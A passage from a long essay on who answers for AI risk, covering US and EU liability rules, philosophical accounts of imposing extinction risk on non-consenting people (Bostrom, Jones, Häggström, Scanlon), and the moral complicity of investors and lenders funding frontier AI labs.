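The United States relies mainly on liability after harm occurs. It has no general federal law on who pays when AI causes harm, so victims use ordinary state negligence and product liability law, and attorneys general use consumer protection law, as in the suits against OpenAI.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis had earlier proposed protecting developers from many lawsuits over AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, provided the developers published details of how it works. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

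The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would instead make large frontier developers hire a licensed outside verifier. According to CSIS, it would set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes. The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which might override the new audit requirements in Illinois and New York.

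Several states are considering giving labs some protection from lawsuits in exchange for accepting inspection. Connecticut will license up to five verifiers in a voluntary trial from July 2027, and courts will be able to consider their findings. An Ohio bill, which was still in committee in early August, goes further. If a verified system caused a harm that the verifier had checked for, the court would presume that the company wasn't liable unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier. A California bill would also protect certified systems.

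Whether this trade returns costs to the labs depends on the quality of the inspections. Good inspections would prevent accidents, but anyone still harmed would find it harder to get compensation. Weil objects that labs would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the state would license the verifiers, and that the Ohio and Connecticut laws would ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The ban would remove one conflict of interest, but verifiers would still depend on the labs for their fees. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS study.

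The European Union relies more on rules set in advance. Its AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines go to public budgets rather than to victims. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make it easier for victims to sue over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and covers software and AI in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove negligence under it, and a court can presume that a defect caused the harm when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. Andrea Bertolini, a professor of private law, thinks it keeps most of the limits that made the old directive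 ineffective. For example, only individuals can claim, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on its own country's ordinary liability law.

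## Judging whether a risk may be imposed on people who have not agreed to it

A lab that paid every damages award in full could still have had no right to put people in danger. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. The neighbour never finds out and has no loss for a court to compensate, but most people would say the man wronged him. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, reports that many philosophers agree. They think we have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, as well as a right not to be harmed by them.

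Judging people only by results would excuse anyone who took a risk and was lucky, and it doesn't help those who must decide before the result is known. In July 1945 American physicists tested the first atomic bomb without fully ruling out that it would set the atmosphere on fire. Three of them had studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) points out that we now know the atmosphere couldn't have ignited, but the people in charge didn't know it then. He found similar wording in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and that the risks needed more research.

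A right not to be exposed to any risk without agreeing to it would forbid almost everything. Driving to the shops, for example, exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death without their agreement. The right could apply only above some probability, but according to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, nobody has found a credible way to derive that threshold. A single threshold would also ignore the reason for taking the risk, treating an ambulance driver who is trying to save a life the same as a street racer who is equally likely to hit a pedestrian.

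### Expected deaths and the Faust parameter

The simplest way to take the reason for imposing a risk into account is to add up the expected gains and losses. Häggström multiplies a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills everyone by eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

Häggström doesn't treat that sum as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. If we include the 10¹⁶ people who, by one estimate, might live on Earth in the future, the same one-in-a-million chance means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. If we include people who might one day live in other galaxies, even a chance of one in 10³⁰ can mean an expected loss of trillions. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, through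 some chain of accidents like the one that followed a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914.

That objection is much weaker against the risks people attribute to frontier AI, because patients and surgeons regularly weigh odds of that size. Dario Amodei put the danger at 10% to 25% in 2023, and Häggström also thinks it is in double digits.

The calculation also needs to include the benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected loss of 8,000 lives, roughly the number of people who die every 70 minutes. If a model brought forward the end of all these deaths by two hours, it would be worth that risk. At a 10% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 800 million lives, or almost thirteen years of deaths at the current rate.

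Some people instead name the highest risk they would accept. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the greatest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström describes the 2% more broadly, as the extinction risk below which Aaronson wouldn't halt AI development. The difference matters because someone might accept 2% for all the answers but much less for a better chatbot. AI has also already helped to produce one of the answers Aaronson gave as an example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in November 2026.

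Häggström mainly warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe after n releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50% at the 35th release. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry only about 0.06%. Competing labs would have to share the 2% total, since six labs that each imposed a 2% risk would together create a risk of about 11%.

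The risks may not be independent, though. If several models are built in much the same way and the first does no harm, we have some reason to trust the others. But labs release new models because these can do more than the old ones, so a good safety record in weaker systems is limited evidence that stronger ones are safe.

### Rights and compensation

Adding up lives ignores whose lives they are, so it could allow a lab to risk a healthy stranger's life because somebody else would gain more. Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, thought individual rights ruled out that kind of trade, but he saw that risk was a problem for his theory. If I have a right that you not break my arm, it isn't obvious whether you violate that right by exposing me to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a broken arm.

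In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considered three responses to a risky act. Society can forbid it, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone who is hurt, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Compensation after the event cannot work for extinction, in or out of court, because no one would be left to pay or be paid. It also leaves people afraid of injuries that no payment would make acceptable.

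A lab could compensate everyone in advance if the risk were small enough. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of death would be $10 a person, or $80 billion for the whole world, which is about what Anthropic raised from its new shares. For a 1% risk, it would be $100,000 a person, or $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. The American figure is high for most countries, but even a tenth of it would bring the total for a 1% risk to $80 trillion, far more than any lab could pay.

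The remaining option is prohibition, which also burdens some people. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that Nozick would let a society stop people from enforcing justice privately, because that endangers others, but would require it to compensate the people it stops. Nozick similarly argued that if we forbid someone with epilepsy to drive for our safety, we should help pay for their taxis. He limited this duty to bans on ordinary activities that are very important in people's lives, so it probably wouldn't cover a company that wanted to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Sick people who would have to wait longer for a cure have a better claim to compensation, which a government could partly meet by spending more on ordinary medical research.

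The rights approach still needs a way to distinguish driving from Russian roulette. Smith suggests that we consider how *normal* a bad outcome would be, as well as how probable it is. When a careful driver hits someone, we look for an explanation, such as a burst tyre or a child who ran into the road, but we don't need one when a revolver with a bullet in it fires. OpenAI's own chief scientist says that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer, which counts heavily against the labs by this standard. If a lab built a superintelligence without knowing how to control it, losing control would hardly need explaining. A catastrophe caused by a slightly better version of today's chatbot would, so this approach could permit most releases and still forbid the most ambitious ones.

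### Fair exchange

Pedestrians tolerate the risk from drivers partly because they also drive, or at least eat food delivered by lorry. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson generalises from this kind of exchange, arguing that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The person at risk must therefore be one of the people who gain, even if the total gains exceed the total losses.

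AI development meets part of this condition. Many people already use chatbots for free, and almost everyone would benefit from a cure for cancer. But a farmer in Malawi who owns no shares faces the same risk of extinction as a founder with billions of dollars, and has no say in the terms. The farmer might still benefit overall, depending on how quickly new medicines reached Malawi and what they cost there.

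The judgment also depends on whether we are assessing AI development as a whole or the decision to race. Suppose racing adds half a percentage point to the chance of extinction and brings the benefits two years earlier. To justify racing, a lab would have to show that getting the benefits two years earlier is worth the extra risk to the farmer. It couldn't show this by citing the total benefits of AI, because the farmer would get most of them from the slower path too.

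Hansson's criterion might have blocked many useful inventions. Nobody could have promised weavers in 1780 that steam power would benefit them, and many became poorer. A defender of the criterion can answer that governments can make a practice fairer by changing its terms. For example, they could guarantee poor countries access to new medicines, or put some of the labs' shares in a public fund, as Senator Sanders has proposed. That would distribute the gains more fairly, but a fair share is worth little to someone if the chance of dying is too high.

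### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principles that allowed it. Under this theory, a form of contractualism, one compares people's complaints one at a time and doesn't add them together, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one person's death.

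Risk makes it difficult to compare people's gains and losses. Suppose that a million children will each develop a permanent limp unless doctors vaccinate them, and that the vaccine will kill one child, but nobody knows which. The vaccine is acceptable if we compare the children's prospects, because each child has good reason to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death to avoid a certain limp. It is unacceptable if we compare the losses they end up with, because the child who dies loses more than any other child gains.

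Johann Frick defends comparing people's prospects in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). A standard objection is that this could justify a lottery in which the loser must undergo a deadly medical experiment, if the research improved everyone's chances of survival. Frick replies that each stage of a plan has to be justifiable. Once the lottery has picked someone, the doctors would have to justify killing a person who no longer has any prospect of gaining. Labs don't pick victims this way, but on this view a lab that finds signs of danger after it has started would have to justify continuing, given what it now knows.

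In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon thought the probability of harm mattered because it affected how much care the person imposing the risk had to take, not because a low probability weakened the victim's complaint. On this view, driving is acceptable if drivers are careful, but it would be hard to justify a lab cutting its safety tests to beat a rival, even if the risk was low.

A risk can be judged by each person's prospects beforehand or by the losses people end up suffering. The choice makes little difference for human extinction, because everyone alive would survive or die together. It matters more for a smaller disaster, such as an AI-assisted epidemic that killed eight million people while everyone else got better medicine.

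People's prospects also differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heart patient would lose a 50% chance of survival if we waited three years for safer AI, and that a healthy student would face a 5% chance of death if we went ahead now. The patient's complaint is ten times as large, so comparing the two individuals' complaints seems to favour going ahead. The student can reply that failing to save someone is different from endangering someone else. A hospital may not impose a 5% risk of death on a visitor to cure a patient. This reply is strong, but weaker here than in the hospital, because the student will probably also need the medicine that AI helps develop one day.

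### Why consent is so hard to get

People who knowingly accept a risk have not had it imposed on them. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Sam Altman, he notes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom a new model might endanger.

In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. If each person on Earth could refuse AI development, any one of them could stop it for everybody else, including people who badly want it. The same rule would have stopped railways and power stations. But Hansson objects to calling a weaker standard "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical idea doesn't transfer well to projects that affect whole societies, and asks for democratic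 consent instead.

For an election to count as consent, AI risk would have to be central to the campaigns and voters would have to understand it. Häggström wrote in August 2025 that neither condition was met. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* sets a higher standard, requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. An American election falls far short of this, since Americans are only about 4% of humanity. Voters would also need to be able to choose a refusal that their governments could enforce, and to change their minds as evidence came in. Even then, a majority can't simply sign away a minority's safety. If 60% of a town voted to play Russian roulette with all its residents, the other 40% would still have grounds to object.

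No earlier technology met a standard of prior consent. Aaronson asks who gave anyone the right to unleash the printing press, electricity or the internet on the world, and by what right anyone would now take AI away from people who want it. This is a good argument against requiring a public vote on every chatbot. It is weaker for superintelligence, because societies could respond to the damage from cars by adding seat belts and speed limits, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone.

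Opinion polls, such as the one the Pew Research Center took in February 2026, can't provide consent, whatever the results. The people who answer don't consent on behalf of those who weren't asked, and someone who answers "no" still faces the same risk. Polls can still be evidence that consent is missing. Häggström cites surveys that suggest a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race to superintelligence, and a lab that claims to act for the public has to explain why it would ignore them. Using ChatGPT isn't consent to the risk either, because a person who cancels the subscription is no safer from extinction.

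### Bostrom's case for going ahead

People who refuse the risk from AI will still die of something else. Bostrom, who helped make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, now argues that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal condition. Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average, and superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

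(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The threshold depends mostly on the 1,400-year life expectancy. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a threshold of 33% if AI raises remaining life expectancy to only 60 years. The threshold also drops, to 44%, if people value each year of life 3% less than the year before it, because the 1,400 years are then worth about 33 of today's years and the 40 years are worth about 18.

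Most people who want to slow down don't want to give up AI forever, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while safety research lowers the danger. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying now, m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

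(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is only about eight months, and the launch goes ahead with almost a 19% chance of killing everyone.

This result depends on a questionable simplification, because Bostrom gets m₀ by assuming that people with 40 years left have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. With eight billion people, that comes to about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom counts. The assumption overstates deaths because most people alive today are unlikely to die soon. With the real rate, about 0.8% a year, the launch under Bostrom's formula would come when the risk is about 6%, which would take roughly a decade. If safety work halved the risk each year, the wait would change less, from 2.6 years to a little over four.

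A rough count of lives gives a similar answer. If superintelligence would have saved everyone who died during a year's delay, the delay would lose about 62 million lives. It would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that put the risk of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and 40% if labs had to make a documented case for safety first, which the paper represents as a 12-month pause. If a catastrophe meant extinction, the pause would save 2.8 billion lives in expectation, about 45 times as many as it would lose. Someone who thinks a year of research would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points should oppose the pause.

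Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The paper therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. An earlier pause might push the work into less careful countries or military projects, or become a permanent ban. It might also let computing power build up, causing a sudden jump when the pause ended. These dangers are serious, but so are the dangers of a badly timed launch.

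Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses to risk surgery, but a lab would impose its risk on everyone, including people who had refused it. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want what the model assumes, because few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom could answer that they have misjudged their own interests, but risking everyone's lives on that basis would be paternalistic.

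*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts only people alive now. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be best when they lower the risk of extinction. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter said its approach obviously shouldn't guide society's decisions. The reply was that voters and governments usually care about even fewer people, since they give little weight to foreigners. That is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't justify leaving anyone out. Bostrom accepts that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

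### How much risk economic growth can justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against higher living standards in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times average annual consumption. Running AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss equal to 6% of consumption (1% × 6) and a gain of 10%. People value their lives more as they get richer, and they should stop running AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, so they should never begin.

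How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (γ = 1), people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the last (γ = 2), they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% risk. When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume.

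Jones's second model has a single risk at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in that model, along with Bostrom's thresholds.

| Model | What AI achieves if it goes well | Other assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom | 1,400 more years of life | All years count equally | 97% |
| Bostrom | 1,400 more years of life | Each year counts 3% less than the last | 44% |
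| Bostrom | 60 more years of life instead of 40 | All years count equally | 33% |
| Jones | 10% growth | γ just above 1 | 35% |
| Jones | 10% growth | γ = 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | 10% growth | γ = 3 | 1.9% |
| Jones | Unlimited consumption | γ = 3 | 2.6% |
| Jones | 10% growth and half the death rate | γ = 3 | 26.5% |

When γ is 3, even unlimited wealth justifies hardly any more risk than 10% growth does, but halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to about one in four. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does, and people can weigh one risk of death directly against another. So the strongest argument for accepting a large risk is medical, and a lab that mainly sells office software can't use that argument without showing that its products will lead to cures.

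Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. If AI makes people rich but doesn't lengthen their lives, that limit falls towards zero as future generations count for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit can rise above 90%, because those generations would live longer too.

Jones found that poorer people should accept more risk than richer people, since they gain more from growth. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry. A decision made by healthy, wealthy people could therefore be too cautious for others. But the people now deciding to race are mostly healthy and wealthy, and they stand to gain things the models leave out, such as profits and fame.

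Jones's and Bostrom's limits would both be lower if extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones accepts that many people would disagree. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

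### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Even a large benefit can't justify a danger that a lab could remove at a reasonable price, because people could have the benefit without the danger. In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of the people who caught it.

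Jones's main example has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even if future generations don't count. If they count as much as one more generation the size of today's, the figure rises to 29.5%.

These inputs are guesses, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, the first dollar spent on safety is worth about three dollars. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would be worth only about 30 cents. The case for spending therefore depends on both the size of the risk and whether safety research works.

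Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year. That is about two-fifths of the $750 billion that the biggest technology companies were expected to spend on the AI build-out in 2026.

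## Judging what a funder contributes to and answers for

Suppose a lab wrongs the public by exposing it to a danger that the lab could reasonably have reduced. The lab needed other people's money to do this, and those people may be complicit, which means morally responsible for helping with, or taking part in, a wrong committed mainly by someone else. Funders can be complicit only if the lab had no right to impose the risk, but the catastrophe doesn't have to happen. Someone who knowingly supplies the revolver for another person to play Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour does wrong even if the gun doesn't fire.

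### Enabling, benefiting and taking part

Sandbu (2012), in *Stakeholder Duties*, imagines a burglar who has just left prison and needs money for lock picks and a crowbar. A friend could lend the money at interest or provide it in exchange for the loot. Either way, most people would say the friend bears some responsibility for the burglaries. Sandbu considers three possible reasons: the money makes the burglaries possible, the friend gains from them, or the burglar acts on the friend's behalf.

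The first reason, enabling, works for the burglar but not, Sandbu thinks, for ordinary investors. A large company raises money from thousands of people, so it can go ahead without any one of them, and someone who buys existing shares gives the company nothing. Investors might still enable the company as a group, with each answering for joining in. But then the people who bought BP's shares when it issued them, perhaps decades ago, would be more responsible for its 2010 oil spill than the people who owned the company at the time, which Sandbu finds hard to believe.

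The argument is weaker for a frontier lab than for an old oil company, because a lab raises money for the activity that creates the risk. Oreskovic describes Anthropic's November share sale as a way to stay ahead in the race and pay for the computers that train its models. Some of the buyers were also significant. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). Those seven companies supplied about 22% of the new money, and a group that contributes that much may well enable some of the lab's work.

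Sandbu also rejects benefit as a ground for responsibility. Many investors make their money by reselling shares, not from anything the company pays them. People with no connection to a company can also gain from its success, such as a trader who sells insurance against its bankruptcy, but nobody would hold that trader responsible for the company's conduct. This doesn't fully answer the case of a chipmaker that owns shares in a lab and gains directly when the lab buys its chips. But the chipmaker would make those sales even if it owned no shares, so the gain bears more on its responsibility as a seller than as an investor.

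That leaves complicity. A company's founders pool their money and set up a board to act for them with it, and they don't need to choose each action in advance. Sandbu borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which Peter lets his wife, Rita, choose a holiday and is then committed to going wherever she decides. People who later buy the founders' shares take their place in the arrangement, so the company acts for them too. Lenders only have a contract with the company, so Sandbu concludes that they usually bear much less responsibility. They may still have to sell their bonds if the company's wrong is grave enough. Shareholders may have an excuse if they didn't know about the wrong or couldn't stop it.

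Anthropic's shareholders could make the unusual excuse that they never authorised recklessness, because the company's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI. Sandbu quotes Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people who limit what their representative may do "own" only the acts they authorised. The excuse is weak for anyone who bought shares after the prospectus had described the dangers at length. A better excuse is that shareholders lack power, since the founders hold a majority of the votes.

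The suppliers' non-voting shares are a further problem for Sandbu, who says shareholders delegate authority to managers partly by voting for them. On that view, a saver with one ordinary voting share has delegated more authority to Anthropic's managers than Nvidia has.

### A lender who pays for a data centre

Suppose a bank lends a developer $10 billion to build a data centre that a frontier lab has agreed to rent for fifteen years. The bank has read the lease, so it knows who will use the building and for what. It sets conditions on the construction, the insurance and any further borrowing. Few other banks could arrange such a large loan, and without it the lab would get its computers a year later.

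On Sandbu's main argument, the bank would bear little responsibility, because its only contract is with the developer and neither company acts on its behalf. A saver with one Anthropic share would be more closely involved. This ranking seems wrong, since the bank knows more than the saver, has helped far more and could have asked for safety conditions.

Sandbu partly anticipates the problem, accepting in a note that a bank does enable a borrower who can't get money elsewhere, and that bank loans may be closer to shares than to bonds. The general conclusion about lenders therefore applies best to people who buy small amounts of bonds that many others would have bought. If the bank later sells its loan in pieces to insurers and pension funds, they will be in roughly that position, but the bank will still have paid for the building.

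The bank still provided the same $10 billion, even if it only wants its interest payments. Unlike a shareholder, it gets nothing extra if the lab beats its rivals, so it has less reason to want the lab to take risks.

### Causing, joining in and intending

The bank's case suggests that causation matters after all. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that accomplices always make a difference to a wrong, but do so through the person who commits it. If someone hires a killer, both help cause the death, but only the person hired does the killing. Likewise, a lab answers for imposing a risk, and a funder answers for helping the lab impose it. The help must have some effect. Someone who lends a burglar a crowbar that the burglar never uses has only tried to help.

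The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin also require a causal contribution in their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, sets out their other conditions. The act must be voluntary, and the person must know, or be in a position to know, that someone is doing wrong and that the act will contribute to it. Lepora and Goodin then compare how much blame different accomplices deserve. A summary of their book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula as

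blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S).

R is how responsible the person is for the act, which depends on knowledge and free choice. B is how bad the main wrong is, and C is how much the person contributed to it. S is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint deserves no blame, because R is zero. A funder who knowingly pays for a lab's plans deserves some blame even if they dislike those plans and S is therefore zero.

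In this example with invented scores, B is 10 and the others run from 0 to 1. An early investor knows the dangers (R = 0.9), provides much of the money (C = 0.4) and fully shares the founders' aims (S = 1), so the investor's blame is 3.6 + 0.9, or 4.5. A saver with R = 0.2, C = 0.00001 and S = 0 gets 0.00002. Nobody can measure blame this precisely, and the second half of the formula adds as much for sharing a petty thief's purpose as for sharing a murderer's. The formula is still a useful reminder that two complicit people can deserve very different amounts of blame.

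In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz puts more weight on joining in. He holds that people act together when their ideas of a shared goal overlap and each does something meant to advance it. His example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. The city would have burned even if any one aircrew had not flown, but in his view everyone who took part shares responsibility for the result. Katz replies that shoppers don't act together with a company in this sense, because they want a dress and don't care whether the company reaches its goals.

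Investors fit Kutz's account better than shoppers do, since they want the company to succeed. A venture investor who funds a lab to help it reach superintelligence first has clearly joined the project. An index-fund saver wants a pension and may never have heard of the lab. The bank lending to the data centre is in between, because it needs the project to earn enough to repay the loan but doesn't care who wins the race.

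Mildenberger (2019), in *Investing and Intentions in Financial Markets*, also considers the investor's state of mind. Suppose a company dumps nuclear waste in the sea. An investor might want the waste there, support the dumping only because it raises profits, merely foresee that their money will help, or know nothing about it. Almost no AI investor wants a catastrophe, but an investor who urges a lab to skip safety tests because delay is expensive supports the dangerous conduct for profit, which is worse than merely foreseeing it.

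Mildenberger thinks investors can do wrong even when their money has no bad effect. For example, an institution might do wrong by buying shares to encourage a technology company to make weapons, even if the company decides not to. By the same reasoning, an investor who asked a lab for fewer safety tests would deserve criticism even if the lab refused. This seems right as a judgment of the investor, but it is less useful for judging the danger to the public, because a billion dollars buys the same number of chips whatever the investor's motives.

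The causal account is the best starting point because it counts the bank as a contributor without making every creditor equally responsible. Funders may then deserve more or less blame for their contribution, depending on what they knew and wanted.

### The objection that one investor makes no difference

A funder might accept all this but reply that the lab would have got the money anyway. Katz tests this reply with two sellers of dresses made by enslaved children. Bob sells them from a cart and might notice a single lost sale. Big Box, a national chain, sells a million a year and would keep stocking them unless sales fell below ten thousand. If only making a difference matters, a shopper should avoid Bob and buy from Big Box, which does far more harm. By the same reasoning, an investor would have more reason to avoid a struggling lab than the richest one, even if the richest one was more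 reckless.

Katz answers that something can help cause a harm without being necessary for it. If ten thousand people each throw a rock at a man, and ten rocks would have killed him, it would be odd to say that none of the throwers caused his death. But Katz accepts that one purchase among a million contributes very little, and doesn't conclude that such purchases are usually wrong all things considered.

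The size of a funder's contribution and the difference it makes can be far apart. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone invests $1 billion in a $100 billion funding round. That is 1% of the money. If the investor had declined, others would have replaced 90% of it, and the lab would have raised $99.9 billion. The general formula is

money added = money supplied × (1 − the fraction others would have replaced),

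so the investment adds only $100 million.

An investor deciding whether to take part should use the $100 million to estimate the effect on the public, but the $1 billion is a better starting point for assigning blame. If a hundred investors each gave a lab $1 billion and each was 90% replaceable, the differences they made separately would add up to only $10 billion. If each answered only for that difference, nobody would answer for the other $90 billion they gave the lab.

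Gardner reaches a similar conclusion by considering an arms dealer who says, "If I don't do it, somebody else will." The dealer makes some arms sales and prevents a competitor from making others. Gardner argues that the two don't simply cancel out, because we have a different relationship to our own wrongs than to other people's. The dealer can use the competitor's sales as a justification only if preventing them was a reason for making the deal. An investor who only wanted a profit therefore can't later use replaceability as a defence, but one who invested to stop a worse lab from taking over can at least try to, if the claim about the worse lab is true.

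Replaceability still affects blame somewhat, since knowingly providing money that a lab couldn't get elsewhere is worse than providing money it could easily replace. It is also a practical reason to invest. If refusing would cost a pension fund a good return and barely reduce the danger, its pensioners might reasonably ask what the refusal achieved.

How much difference a choice makes also depends on who is choosing. Suppose thirty of the hundred investors are pension funds that decide together. If they withdrew, the lab would have to find $30 billion, and other investors might replace only 40% of it. The group's decision would then change the lab's funding by $18 billion. If each fund decided separately and other investors would replace 90% of its money, the thirty decisions would seem to add up to only $3 billion.

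Even a small addition can matter when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose the $100 billion round raises the chance of an accident that kills eight million people by 0.1 percentage points, which amounts to an expected 8,000 deaths. If the risk rises in proportion to the money, the investor's $1 billion accounts for 80 of those deaths and the extra $100 million for eight. The benefits of the lab's work belong in the same calculation.

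Risk may rise in steps instead. If a lab buys computers in $10 billion blocks, an extra $100 million will usually buy nothing, but one time in a hundred it will complete a block, so the average effect is the same. This doesn't hold for a lab with a large reserve, which can cover a small shortfall without changing its plans, much as Big Box can ignore a lost sale. Anthropic is probably closer to that case because it has a huge cash reserve.

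Demand for Anthropic's stock suggests that the company could have replaced almost any single buyer. The offering was six to seven times oversubscribed, according to Lim (2026), in *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors*. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, cautions that such orders are padded and don't commit anyone to buy. But even a third of that demand would have been about twice the $81 billion of stock on sale.

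OpenAI had more trouble raising money. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that investors showed less interest than the company expected, so it cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. By early November, it had reportedly raised $11 billion at the lower valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). An investor who stayed out of that round could have left a real gap. So we can't assume that money for AI labs is always 90% replaceable, or even that the figure is the same for two labs in the same month.

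### New shares, existing shares and the cost of capital

The crypto exchange FTX paid about $500 million for new Anthropic shares in 2022, most of what Anthropic raised in that round. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's creditors and not to Anthropic. FTX therefore enabled Anthropic's work in a way that the later buyers did not, though it no longer owns the shares. This weakens Sandbu's BP argument. Someone who funds a company's start can remain responsible for its foreseeable results after selling their shares, and later owners are responsible for what they let the company do.

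Later buyers can still help a company a little. Mildenberger relays the philosopher William Irvine's reply that demand for old shares encourages companies to issue new ones.

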